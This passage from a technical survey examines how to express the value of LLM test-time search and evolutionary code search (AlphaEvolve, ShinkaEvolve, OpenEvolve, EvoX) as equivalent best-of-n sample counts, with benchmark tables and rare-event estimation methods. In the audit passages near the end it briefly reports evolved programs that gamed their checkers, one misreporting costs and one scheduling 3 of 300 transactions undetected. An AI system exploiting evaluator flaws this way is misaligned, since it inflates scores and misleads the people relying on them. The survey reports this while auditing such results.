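Later comparisons have not produced a general conversion rate either. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) generated more than 30 billion tokens with eight open models of 7 to 235 billion parameters and found that no method was best in every case. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that the best method depends heavily on the model, the reward model and the problem's difficulty.

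### Searches worth less than they cost

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compares several searches on 23 sets of mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote the solutions and a matching reward model scored them. The table converts the amount of text each method generated into a number of complete solutions, using the average solution length in the best-of-8 runs. AIME is a competition for American high-school students.

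| Method | Text generated, in solutions | Average accuracy, 23 sets | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 8 | 72.7% | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| Best of six at each step | 5.5 | 71.6% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Beam search | 20 | 71.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |
| MCTS | 87 | 71.2% | 26.7% | 23.3% |
| Eight samples, perfect selection | 8 | 79.8% | 23.3% | 20.0% |

Beam search generated as much text as 20 complete solutions and MCTS as much as 87, yet both scored below best-of-8 on average. The differences are not statistically significant, so a fair estimate is that each method was equivalent to about eight samples. Choosing the best of six candidates at each step was slightly but significantly worse than best-of-8. It also generated less text, so it may have done about as well as best-of-n would with the same amount of text.

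These counts are far below the theoretical limits for choosing block by block, so very little of the selection went into getting the answer right. Picking the best of six blocks at each of nine steps, about the average here, can make a solution up to 6^9, or about 10 million, times more likely.

The order was reversed on the 30 AIME problems from 2024, where beam search solved nine and best-of-8 solved five. Eight samples with perfect selection would have solved seven, so even then beam search was worth more than eight samples on this exam, though this conclusion depends on a difference of two problems.

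The overall average also depends heavily on one of the 23 sets, a collection of multiple-choice science and mathematics questions on which MCTS scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Without that set, MCTS would average 73.0% and best-of-8 72.6%, putting MCTS slightly ahead instead of slightly behind.

Cinquin and colleagues blame the reward model, whose scores near the end of a solution correlated with whether the answer was correct at about 0.5, but at only about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Best-of-8 used only the score at the end of each solution, whereas beam search also had to rely on the early scores.

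Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) view MCTS more favourably in *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling*, describing it as consistently more accurate than best-of-n when it has a good scorer. In their tests, MCTS with 12 rounds was slightly more accurate than beam search with eight beams and generated fewer tokens. In tests by Cinquin and colleagues, MCTS generated more than four times as many tokens as beam search. The number of tokens MCTS generates evidently depends a great deal on its setup.

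One such choice is when to stop. Kim and colleagues' system stops as soon as it finds a solution that scores above a threshold, or when no unfinished solution can still reach the threshold. The system can check the second condition because a solution's score is the product of its step scores, none of which is above 1, so adding a step never raises it. This strict test ended only about 5% of searches early, so Kim and colleagues relaxed it by ignoring branches with a poor first step.

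Two methods that use the same number of tokens can also take very different amounts of time. Best-of-n can generate all its samples in parallel, but each round of ordinary MCTS must wait for the scores from the previous round.

### Averaging over problems

A single count for a whole test can be misleading even when the scoring is perfect. Suppose the base model solves half the problems with probability 0.5 per try and the other half with probability 10^(−6), and we can recognise every correct answer. With n samples per problem, best-of-n then solves an average share of

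½·(1 − 0.5^n) + ½·(1 − (1 − 10^(−6))^n).

Ten samples solve 49.95% of the problems, which is nearly all the easy ones, and 16 samples pass 50%. To reach 75%, best-of-n also has to solve half the hard problems, which takes about 693,000 samples per problem.

Near 50% accuracy, a small measurement error greatly changes the equivalent sample count. Best-of-n needs six samples to reach 49% and about 20,000 to reach 51%. On a test of 500 problems, the standard error at 50% accuracy is about 2.2 percentage points, so the test can't distinguish a search equivalent to six samples from one equivalent to 20,000.

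The overall accuracy also doesn't show which problems a search solved. Suppose one search solves the easy half of the problems and another solves the hard half. Both have an equivalent count of 16 because both solve 50%, even though the hard problems each take an average of a million independent tries to solve.

Calculating a rarity-matched count for each problem avoids this, but then we have to decide how to combine the counts. For a search that solves every problem, the counts are 2 for the easy half and a million for the hard half. Their mean is 500,001 and their geometric mean is about 1,400.

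If the base model has no chance of solving the hard half, best-of-n never gets past 50%, so a search that does better has no equivalent sample count. A zero chance of success is hard to establish by sampling. If 2,048 tries all fail, we can be 95% confident only that the chance is below about one in 680.

A tree search that takes every step from the base model, with the same sampling settings, can only produce solutions that the base model could have written in a single sample. If such a search finds a correct solution, independent sampling would eventually find one too, although it might take an enormous number of samples. This is no longer guaranteed if the search shows the model its earlier attempts, because the model is then answering a different prompt.

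A flawed scorer may fail to choose a correct solution even when one is among the samples. In Cinquin and colleagues' experiments, at least one of eight samples was correct 79.8% of the time, but choosing with the reward model gave an accuracy of only 72.7%. With the same reward model, best-of-n might never reach 79.8%, however many samples it drew.

Grading only the final answer can also keep the counts small. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would be right once in a thousand tries. For that model, finding the right number has a rarity-matched count of 1,000, even if a valid derivation is far rarer.

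### Revising earlier answers

Reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before they answer, can search without a separate tree by reading an earlier answer and trying to improve it. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compares chains of up to eight successive answers with the same number of independent ones, using the AIME 2025 problems and models including Qwen3-14B and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

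The independent answers gave better results, both on these problems and on programming tasks, even when an ideal checker picked the best answer from each chain. Eight successive answers were therefore worth fewer than eight independent samples.

Later answers stuck closely to earlier ones, and this was a larger problem than the longer prompts. When Gu and colleagues put up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code in front of programming questions, Gemini's accuracy on single answers hardly changed. But on one AIME problem whose correct answer was 735, Qwen3-14B gave nearly the same faulty argument in its seventh and eighth answers and got 147 both times.

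The models also used fewer thinking tokens once they were given an earlier answer. Gemini's thinking fell below an average of 2,000 tokens per answer in long chains on the programming tasks. Eight successive answers can therefore take less compute than eight independent ones, and the gap might be smaller at equal compute.

Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, found similar repetition in longer runs. They tested three ways of revising answers with three models on olympiad mathematics and reasoning games. Within the first four rounds, an average of 53.8% of runs had settled into a group of similar answers that they were unlikely to leave. With GPT OSS 120B alone, revising answers did not consistently solve more problems than 60 independent attempts.

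Switching models at random during a run solved 3.3 percentage points more problems than independent sampling, and it beat 60 independent attempts from the same mixture of models in almost every test. The mixed runs were therefore usually equivalent to more than 60 samples. It is hard to say how many more, because independent sampling improves so slowly at that point that gaining a few percentage points could take a great many extra samples.

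These figures count a problem as solved if a correct answer appears at any stage. Researchers call the share of problems solved this way *coverage*, a different meaning from the average density ratio in the previous section. Coverage is useful only if someone can recognise the correct answer when it appears. Simple mixtures were also more likely to abandon a correct answer later in the run. For one of the methods, a version that balanced switching between models against using the strongest one raised final accuracy by 2.2 points on one set of olympiad problems.

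Models can also learn to backtrack within a single answer. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, trained small models from scratch on CountDown, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, and on Sudoku with about 60 of the 81 cells empty. Some models learned from complete search records, including dead ends, while others learned only from correct solutions and used best-of-n.

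At equal compute, best-of-n did better than backtracking on CountDown but worse on Sudoku. Qin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to depth. A CountDown solution takes only three operations, and there are 1,152 possible paths. In Sudoku, a model that filled each of 60 cells correctly 90% of the time would complete the grid about once in 560 tries, so correcting mistakes along the way helps much more.

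Reinforcement learning changed the comparison on CountDown. The backtracking model then solved nearly 70% of the puzzles at its largest budget, although the search it had learned from solved only 57%. The other model now solved more than 40% on its first try, but its samples became less varied, so extra samples helped less. An equivalent count measured before this training would be wrong for either model afterwards.

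### A move, a step or a whole answer

The count also depends on what we treat as one sample. *Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue et al., 2025) describes a tree search in which each node is a complete answer. At each step, the search either generates a new answer or tries to improve an existing one. It estimates a probability distribution over the score each option will lead to, draws a random value from each distribution, and follows the option with the highest value, so it occasionally explores uncertain options.

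Misaki and colleagues tested tree search on programming-contest problems, where running the supplied tests gives each answer a score. With the model DeepSeek-V3, the search performed about as well as independent sampling up to 64 answers, then performed better as the budget grew to 512. By contrast, Snell and colleagues' beam search lost its advantage as the budget grew.

Tree searches on mathematics problems can branch without limit because a language model can always write another answer to the same prompt. In Go, a 19 × 19 board offers at most 362 moves, including passing. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021) describes Go programs that searched over only a random sample of the possible moves. A program that sampled 50 moves was almost as strong as one that could consider them all, so sampling more could add little.

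Search is still extremely valuable in Go. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared two versions of AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. One played the move to which its neural network gave the highest probability. The other used the same network to guide a tree search for five seconds per move. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, the first version was rated 3,055 and the second 5,185.

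Matching the search by sampling n moves from the network and keeping the best requires a way to decide which is best. If we use the network's own probabilities, a large n gives us the first version again, which is 2,130 points too weak. With a perfect judge, a few dozen samples might be enough in most positions, but then nearly all the strength would come from the judge. The tree search has few moves to choose from and uses its computation to judge them by working out where they lead.

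If a sample is instead a whole game, the network without search would need about 210,000 samples on average to win once, because the standard Elo formula gives a player 2,130 points weaker about one win in 210,000 games. This is an extrapolation, and a player can't restart a real match.

Matching every move the search makes in a game would take far more tries still, because the moves' probabilities multiply, as token probabilities do in an answer.

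Even when it plays without search, AlphaGo Zero's network gets much of its strength from search, because it learned by imitating the moves that tree search chose in 29 million games against itself. The same search would have a far higher equivalent best-of-n sample count if it were measured against an untrained network.

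## Evolving programs with language models

Dawkins's program varied its phrase through random typing errors. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems from Google DeepMind, apply the same cumulative selection to computer programs. A language model writes the variations, so most are sensible changes to working code.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) improves programs in a loop. The user supplies a first program, which can be very crude, and a checker that runs and scores candidate programs. In each round, AlphaEvolve puts a parent program and a few others from its database in a prompt, usually with their scores. The language model replies with changes to the parent. AlphaEvolve applies the changes, runs the checker and stores the new program with its score. Promising programs appear in later prompts, where the model can build on them.

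One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was the kissing problem, which is to find the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, it found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record.

FunSearch evolves a single function of up to 20 lines with small language models and uses millions of samples. AlphaEvolve, a newer system, evolves whole files with stronger models and needs only thousands. Open-source successors include OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports better scores than the other two on six of nine problems at matched budgets, but finding an equivalent best-of-n count for any of these systems requires comparing it with independent samples, not with another evolutionary system.

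### Which prompt the samples come from

The prompts in an evolutionary run keep changing, and most contain programs from earlier rounds, so the natural base distribution is the model's answers to the first prompt. That prompt may include the user's seed program, which can already contain much of the final result. If the seed program for the kissing problem already placed 592 spheres, an independent sample would need to add only one to match AlphaEvolve, while a sample that started from a bare description of the problem would have to place all 593.

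Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve without evolution by giving the model the same initial program every time. They did this on the kissing problem and on a search for faster ways to multiply matrices, and the full method did significantly better on both. But they plot scores averaged over several targets against the fraction of the compute budget, and don't give the number of programs, so we can't read an equivalent sample count off the curves.

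*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) drops the database of programs and samples edits to the best solution so far. Although this can look like independent sampling, it is still sequential search because each improvement changes the prompt.

In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), AlphaEvolve worked on 67 mathematical problems, mostly in a mode where each program is itself a search. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction any earlier program found. After 500 such programs, the final construction may be the result of almost 14 hours of computation, whereas an independent program that starts from nothing gets 100 seconds. A fairer test would give the independent program more time, since giving it the best construction so far would make it part of a sequential search.

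The equivalent sample count also depends on the model. On one of the simpler problems, Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve needed about twice as many calls with a cheap model as with an expensive one. Some runs also mix models. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to fill grids with as many ones as possible while avoiding a forbidden pattern, and determined three previously unknown maximums. Over the first 300 rounds, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote about 53% of the programs, Claude Opus 4.6 about 33% and Claude Sonnet 3.7 the rest, though Opus joined only after round 100. The independent samples used for comparison could come from the same mixture or from Opus alone. Opus alone would probably reach a given score in fewer samples, which would lower the equivalent count.

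Hints in the prompt can favour one method over another. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing 26 circles into a square to maximise the sum of their radii includes expert advice, such as putting larger circles near the centre. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) ran ShinkaEvolve three times with this advice and three times with almost none. It reached its best-known result in all three runs with the advice and in one of the others, though three runs each are too few to rule out luck. Independent samples reached a slightly smaller sum with the advice (2.626) than without it (2.632), perhaps because its writers had tuned it to ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes.

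Restating the problem had a larger effect. On a problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, where lower scores are better, every method reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then let the programs search a wider class of functions, and every method, including independent sampling, reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget. That score may well be impossible under the old formulation, in which case it has no equivalent best-of-n sample count there.

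### Twenty dollars of evolution against twenty dollars of sampling

Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with independent sampling on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with the same prompts and $20 per method. ShinkaEvolve used a mixture of Gemini 2.5 models and ran for 500 to 800 generations. The independent programs came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. AlphaEvolve's published scores are only for reference, since its budget was probably much larger and its prompts contained more expert knowledge. These are four of the nine problems:

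| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Best independent sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 |
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems. On two of those four, all the methods reached nearly the same value, which may be the best possible. Such ties show that the value is easy to reach, but they can't show which method searches more effectively.

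An earlier workshop paper, *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Tang and colleagues), had put the figure at eight of nine. Part of the difference is the prompt. The earlier paper's circle-packing prompt included a function that calculates the largest possible radii for any set of centres, and 1,000 independent samples found the same packing as ShinkaEvolve. In the later paper, 2,000 samples with a plainer prompt did not find it. If only one of the 1,000 samples succeeded, the comparison is weak evidence that the prompt helped, because a single success among 3,000 equally good samples would be in the smaller batch a third of the time.

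The later paper also tested a simple sequential method. It has the model write 20 programs, shows it three that ran successfully, chosen at random regardless of score, and asks for 20 more. This method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, so most of ShinkaEvolve's added complexity was apparently unnecessary at this budget.

Results on other tasks were mixed. Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten heuristic optimisation problems when each method wrote 50 programs. Each of those eight evolutionary runs was therefore equivalent to fewer than 50 independent samples, as far as single runs can show. But in ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, independent sampling matched AIDE, an evolutionary system built for such competitions, in only two.

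Noise in the scores can distort such comparisons. In another test, the methods designed procedures for answering competition mathematics questions with a small model. The winning designs scored well partly because of lucky evaluations, and their accuracy fell when Gideoni and colleagues evaluated them more times. After ten evaluations, ShinkaEvolve's design, the best of about 60, had a 49% chance of beating the best of 50 independent ones, so its equivalent sample count was roughly 50.

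### Sampling from evolution's own candidates

*EvoFlux* (Bhandari, Yue and colleagues, 2026) evolves plans for using software tools, rather than evolving source code. A plan might consist of looking up papers, passing the results to a second tool and writing a summary. A judge model rates each working plan from 1 to 10, and a plan that fails gets 0. With the small model Qwen3.5-4B and 18 candidates per task, the search averaged 3.94, compared with 3.91 for a baseline labelled best-of-18. The 18 evolved candidates seem to have been worth only slightly more than 18 independent ones.

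The baseline's 18 candidates came from the plans EvoFlux had already evolved. Bhandari and colleagues drew them at random from that pool, took the highest score, and averaged that score over 50 repeats. If a pool contains 18 plans, drawing 18 different ones always includes the evolved winner, and drawing with replacement includes it 64% of the time. The baseline's average would therefore be close to EvoFlux's even if evolution had greatly improved the plans.

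The small gap in EvoFlux's favour doesn't show that evolution helped. The baseline draws from the pool and can't beat the best plan in it, so it could at most have tied EvoFlux.

Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that a best-of-n test would need n fresh plans from the model. Their closest figure is 1.55, the average score after up to ten attempts to produce a first working plan. This suggests fresh plans would score much lower than 3.91, but 1.55 isn't a best-of-n score for any n, because each attempt after the first could use the previous error message and the attempts stopped once a plan worked.

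### Many short runs or a few long ones

Evolutionary runs vary in outcome, so researchers can start several and keep the best result. This is best-of-k with each run as one sample. How they divide the budget among runs matters a lot for evolution, but makes no difference for true best-of-n.

In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran OpenEvolve and two related methods, EvoX and AdaEvolve, on five tasks with gpt-5-mini. They gave each method 40 separate runs, or "seeds", per task, with 200 iterations per run. They then used the logs to calculate the expected best score for any number of runs and any run length up to 200 iterations.

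The table shows two of the tasks, and higher scores are better on both. The Heilbronn problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The Cloudcast task is to plan a cheap way of broadcasting data.

| Task and method | Average of one run | Best of 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn, AdaEvolve | 0.03039 | 0.03498 |
| Heilbronn, EvoX | 0.02955 | 0.03523 |
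| Heilbronn, OpenEvolve | 0.02931 | 0.03388 |
| Cloudcast, AdaEvolve | 0.00150 | 0.00159 |
| Cloudcast, OpenEvolve | 0.00133 | 0.00152 |
| Cloudcast, EvoX | 0.00119 | 0.00182 |

AdaEvolve is the best choice for a single run of either task, and EvoX is the best for 40 runs. On Cloudcast, EvoX ranks last with one run and first with 40. An erratic method can overtake a steady one over many runs because only the best run counts. If one run in 20 is exceptional, 40 runs have an 87% chance of including at least one.

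However, the right-hand column depends on luck. There is only one way to choose 40 runs out of 40, so each figure is the score of a single program. The EvoX lead on Cloudcast may not be real, because a later audit found that a top-scoring EvoX program on this task had misreported its costs.

The best way to divide a budget also depends on the method. With a total of about 800 iterations on PRISM, a task about scheduling language-model servers, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 iterations and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. Any estimate of how many independent samples match 800 evolved programs therefore needs to include the number and length of the runs.

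### What one candidate costs

An evolved program uses more tokens than an independent sample because its prompt contains the parent program and others from the database. Counting candidates ignores this difference. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) measures it on the same five tasks. An evolved candidate used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens on average, depending on the method and task, and an independent sample used between 4,000 and 6,000. The average ratio was 5.7.

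A run of 200 evolved candidates uses as many tokens as more than 1,100 independent samples, so it saves tokens only if its equivalent best-of-n sample count is higher than that. Accounting for token use lowers the run's score on Chis-Ciure and Levin's search-efficiency scale by about 0.8.

Oved and colleagues sampled 8,000 independent programs per task from the task description alone. The table gives the range of evolution's lead in score across the three methods, excluding programs that cheated the checker.

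| Task | Lead at equal candidates | Lead at equal tokens | Sampling's gain from its last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 31% to 33% | 23% to 28% | 1.37% |
| Cloudcast | 2% to 6% | −1% to 5% | 3.63% |
| Circle packing | 2% to 4% | 1% to 4% | 0.00% |
| Transaction scheduling | 3% to 4% | 2% to 4% | 0.44% |
| PRISM | under 1% | under 1% | 0.38% |

The equal-token comparison uses about a fifth of the evolutionary runs because the independent samples run out first. Evolution's scores were still rising at that point, so a larger budget might increase its lead.

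Only OpenEvolve on Cloudcast tied with sampling within the margin of error, scoring 1% lower. It is the only one of the 15 cases that gives a usable estimate of the equivalent sample count, because several thousand independent samples did about as well as one or two thousand evolved candidates.

The leads also depend on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution's lead on Cloudcast was 53% to 59% when both methods used the same number of tokens. Counting model calls instead of candidates hardly changes the results, because an evolutionary call with gpt-5-mini still costs 3.3 to 4.4 times as much as a sampling call.

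Before the audit, AdaEvolve's score on transaction scheduling was five times that of independent sampling. Its best program had scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions, and the checker didn't detect that the other 297 were missing. Without such programs, AdaEvolve's lead was 2%. An equivalent best-of-n sample count for the original score would have measured how rarely the model writes a program that exploits this flaw, rather than how rarely it writes a good scheduler.

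### Two thousand calls and two million programs

*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) describes an agent that forms a hypothesis, predicts a result, changes its code and compares the outcome with the prediction. The agent wrote a program for finding recurring patterns in DNA that outperformed a standard tool. Smith calls the approach more efficient than evolution for problems where scoring a solution takes little compute, because the agent made 2,100 calls to a language model, while FunSearch used 2 million programs to find one mathematical construction.

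Smith's search and FunSearch had different goals and used different models, so they have no common base distribution or score. We therefore can't conclude that each of Smith's calls was worth about 950 of FunSearch's programs. We also can't tell from either total whether one independent sample in 100 would have solved the DNA problem, or one in a billion.

Smith's calls and FunSearch's programs are also different units, because one call can involve reading earlier results, writing code, testing it and trying again. By Smith's account, FunSearch's 2 million programs cost $800 to $1,400, or less than a tenth of a cent each. The two searches would have cost the same if each of Smith's calls cost between 38 and 67 cents.

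Smith later compared the agent with independent samples from the same model and prompt on the same DNA problem, which is the comparison that could support a conversion. Seven of ten versions of the agent failed to beat independent sampling. The full version did worse than sampling and used seven to eight times as many tokens. On separate test data, the agent's best program and the best independently sampled program scored within 0.002 of each other.

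### When no sample reaches the score

Often none of the independent samples reaches the evolved score, so the data give only a lower limit on the count. After n misses, the rarity-matched count is at least about n/3 at 95% confidence, as in the earlier example of 2,048 failed tries. None of the 2,000 programs that Gideoni and colleagues drew for the kissing problem placed more than 438 spheres. For that model, prompt and five-minute running time, matching AlphaEvolve's 593 therefore takes more than about 670 samples on average. The true count could be 1,000 or 10^40, or the model might be unable to write such a program at all.

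A single success doesn't narrow the range much. One success in 2,000 samples gives an estimate of 2,000 samples per success, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 360 to 79,000.

A larger pool of samples raises the limit only in proportion to its size. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) introduces TTT-Discover, a search with 50 steps of 512 attempts each, and compares it with the best of 25,600 independent samples from the same model. If all 25,600 samples fall short of the search's result, the equivalent best-of-n count is above about 8,500. To show that a count is above a billion, we would need 3 billion failed samples, or about 15 trillion tokens at 5,000 tokens per sample.

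TTT-Discover also trains the model on the problem during the search, so a best-of-n count measured against the original model reflects training as well as search. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) runs a version without training, which picks eight parents per step and generates 64 candidates from each. Independent samples from the original model are a cleaner baseline for that version.

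A small lead in score can also be equivalent to a very large number of independent samples. On circle packing, the best evolutionary methods led by only 4%, but independent sampling gained nothing from its last 4,000 programs, so the number it would need to catch up is unknown. On the Heilbronn problem, the reported ratios imply that the best of 8,000 independent programs scored at most about 0.027. Each evolutionary method's average score across single runs of 200 candidates was higher.

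These limits apply only to the base distribution that produced the samples. EvoX with gpt-5-mini averaged 2.614 per run on circle packing, while the best of 8,000 independent gpt-5-mini programs scored no more than about 2.55. But Gideoni and colleagues, using Gemini 2.5 Pro and a different prompt, found a packing that scored 2.632 among at most 2,000 independent programs.

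## Estimating a count too large to sample

Failed samples raise the lower limit on a count only in proportion to their number, so nobody will confirm a count of 10^40 by drawing independent samples. But a tail probability of 10^(−40) is the product of 40 probabilities of one in ten, and a few hundred samples are enough to estimate each of those. *Multilevel splitting* sets a series of rising score levels, estimates how often a sample that has passed one level also passes the next, and multiplies the results. Walter (2014), in *Point Process-based Monte Carlo estimation*, traces the idea to Kahn and Harris in 1951.

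### Discarding the worst sample

The adaptive version of the method finds its own levels as it goes. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Draw N samples from the base distribution and score them.
2. Discard the sample with the lowest score, and replace it with a fresh sample from the part of the base distribution that scores higher.
3. Repeat step 2 until all N samples have reached the target score s, and count the replacements, M.
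4. Estimate p(s) as (1 − 1/N)^M.

Each replacement keeps N − 1 of the N samples, so with N = 100 it multiplies the estimate by 0.99. About 9,160 replacements bring the estimate down to 10^(−40).

The error comes from chance variation in M. When the sample in one of the pool's 100 places is the worst, a random sample with a higher score replaces it, which is exactly one step of pure adaptive search. The number of replacements at each place therefore has a Poisson distribution with mean ln(1/p), and their total, M, has one with mean N·ln(1/p). For N = 100 and p = 10^(−40), the mean of M is 9,210 and the standard deviation is 96. Another 96 replacements would multiply the estimate by 0.99^96, or 0.38, so the typical error is a factor of about 2.6.

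Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, prove that the estimated probability is exactly right on average. The equivalent count is estimated by taking the reciprocal of that probability, which gives a count that is too high on average. With N = 100 and a true count of 10^40, for example, the average estimated count is 2.5 × 10^40. When there are several runs, it is therefore better to average the probabilities before taking the reciprocal.

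A larger pool reduces the error. An error of 10% requires a pool of about 9,300 samples and 860,000 draws in total, while ordinary sampling would need 10^42 draws. The algorithm can also discard several samples at a time and draw their replacements in parallel. Bréhier and colleagues show that the estimate is still right on average, although discarding one at a time gives the best accuracy for a given amount of computation when the pool is large.

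The Poisson result requires a continuous score, as *Rare Event Simulation and Splitting for Discontinuous Random Variables* (2015) points out. Dawkins's phrase has only 29 possible scores, so ties are common. One could use those scores as the levels, but among random phrases with at least 27 correct characters, only one in 729 has all 28. A pool of 100 such phrases would include the full phrase in 13% of runs, and the other runs would give an estimate of zero.

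All-or-nothing scoring is worse, because every sample scores zero and splitting has no intermediate levels to use. Like sequential search, splitting needs partial credit. A second, smoother score that rises along with the real one can provide the levels. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) recommends building such a substitute when the property of interest is nearly always absent.

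### Why each replacement has to be a fresh draw

The calculations above assume that each replacement is an independent draw from the part of the base distribution above the threshold. Drawing ordinary samples until one passes would again require 10^40 draws. In practice, the algorithm copies a surviving sample and changes the copy through a random walk that stays above the threshold, much as Reaume and colleagues did for pure adaptive search. It also rejects some moves so that candidates keep the same relative frequencies as in the base distribution. If each replacement takes 1,000 moves, 9,160 replacements require scoring about 9 million candidates.

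For text, Dorman and colleagues cut an answer at a random point and have the model rewrite the rest. When all answers have the same length, accepting every rewrite that stays above the threshold preserves the base proportions. But a late cut changes little, and an early one may lose whatever made the answer score well.

Bréhier and colleagues note that such walks introduce bias and make the samples resemble each other, and that these problems disappear only as the number of moves grows without limit. If the walks are too short, the pool fills with near-copies of a few ancestors. A hundred samples may then carry no more information than five, and the error is much larger than a factor of 2.6.

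A walk can also miss a whole region of answers. Suppose one base answer in a million uses an unusual method, and one in a thousand of those reaches the score s. Ordinary answers reach s with probability 10^(−40). The true tail probability is then about 10^(−9), but 100 starting samples will almost certainly include no unusual answer. Fresh draws at each threshold would correct this, because unusual answers would make up a growing share of the remaining distribution as the threshold rose. Small changes to ordinary answers might never produce an unusual one. The estimate would then be near 10^(−40), and the equivalent count would be too high by 31 orders of magnitude. Repeating the calculation probably wouldn't reveal the mistake, because other runs would give similar results.

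Hartmann, in *Sampling rare events*, used a check that can catch this. He studied how well two random sequences of letters match, a standard calculation in comparing proteins. His method makes high-scoring pairs more likely by a known factor and divides that factor out afterwards, instead of raising a threshold. In a test case, he started some walks from random pairs, which score low, and others from identical pairs, which have the highest possible score. Once the two groups had the same average score, he could treat the walks as no longer depending on where they started. In the later protein runs, the walks with the strongest bias towards high scores never stabilized, and he left them out.

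The search has already supplied a high-scoring starting point, which can be used to check the estimated count. If walks that start there never mix with walks that start from ordinary samples, the estimate is unreliable.

The search's history can't replace the fresh draws. An evolutionary program makes new candidates by altering earlier winners, so its candidates don't follow the base proportions.

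### Nested sampling

Statisticians use almost the same algorithm, called *nested sampling*, to calculate averages that depend mostly on a tiny part of a distribution. Skilling introduced it in 2006. Each step replaces the worst sample in a pool of N samples with a new one drawn from the part of the distribution that scores higher. After i replacements, about e^(−i/N) of the distribution still lies above the last discarded score. To estimate the average, the algorithm multiplies each discarded score by the share of the distribution cut off at that step and adds up the results.

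Walter shows that this is the same calculation as in splitting, with e^(−1/N) in place of 1 − 1/N. For N = 100 the two factors are 0.99005 and 0.99, but the difference compounds over thousands of replacements. At a true probability of 10^(−40), the estimate using e^(−1/N) is 58% too high on average, while the one using 1 − 1/N is unbiased.

One run gives the whole tail, not just its last point, so it can also supply a score-matched count. Write v_i for the share remaining after i replacements. Best-of-n ends up between the shares v_i and v_(i−1) with probability

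(1 − v_i)^n − (1 − v_(i−1))^n.

Multiplying each discarded score by this probability and summing the results gives best-of-n's average score. This works for any n whose typical winner lies within the range of scores the run has covered. The score-matched count is the smallest n at which best-of-n's average reaches the search's average score.

### Extrapolating from ordinary samples

To use much less compute, one can draw a few thousand ordinary samples, fit a curve to their scores and read the tail probability off the curve. The estimate then depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve beyond the data. The table gives the rarity-matched count for three distributions with the same mean and standard deviation. The power law is a rescaled Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

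| Standard deviations above the mean | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 million | 400 | 620 |
| 10 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 60,000 | 4,800 |
| 20 | 3.6 × 10^88 | 1.3 billion | 38,000 |

Under a normal distribution, the natural logarithm of the count grows roughly as half the square of the distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. At 20 standard deviations, moving another 0.1 standard deviations from the mean multiplies the count by more than seven.

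A modest improvement can have an astronomical best-of-n count. Suppose a score is the sum of 400 independent, normally distributed parts with equal standard deviations, and a search raises every part by one standard deviation. About one ordinary sample in 6.3 does that well on any single part. The total rises by 400 times a part's standard deviation, but its own standard deviation is only √400 = 20 times a part's, so it ends up 20 standard deviations above its mean. Matching that by best-of-n would take about 3.6 × 10^88 samples. A search that could work on one part at a time would need about 2,500 tries, or 6.3 per part.

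Even if the scores are exactly normally distributed, a small error in the estimated standard deviation can greatly change the estimated count. With 50 samples, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 10%. If it is 10% too small, a score that appears to be 20 standard deviations above the mean is really only 18 above, and the estimated count is too high by a factor of about 3.5 × 10^16. With 5,000 samples, the typical error is 1%, which still changes the count by a factor of about 50.

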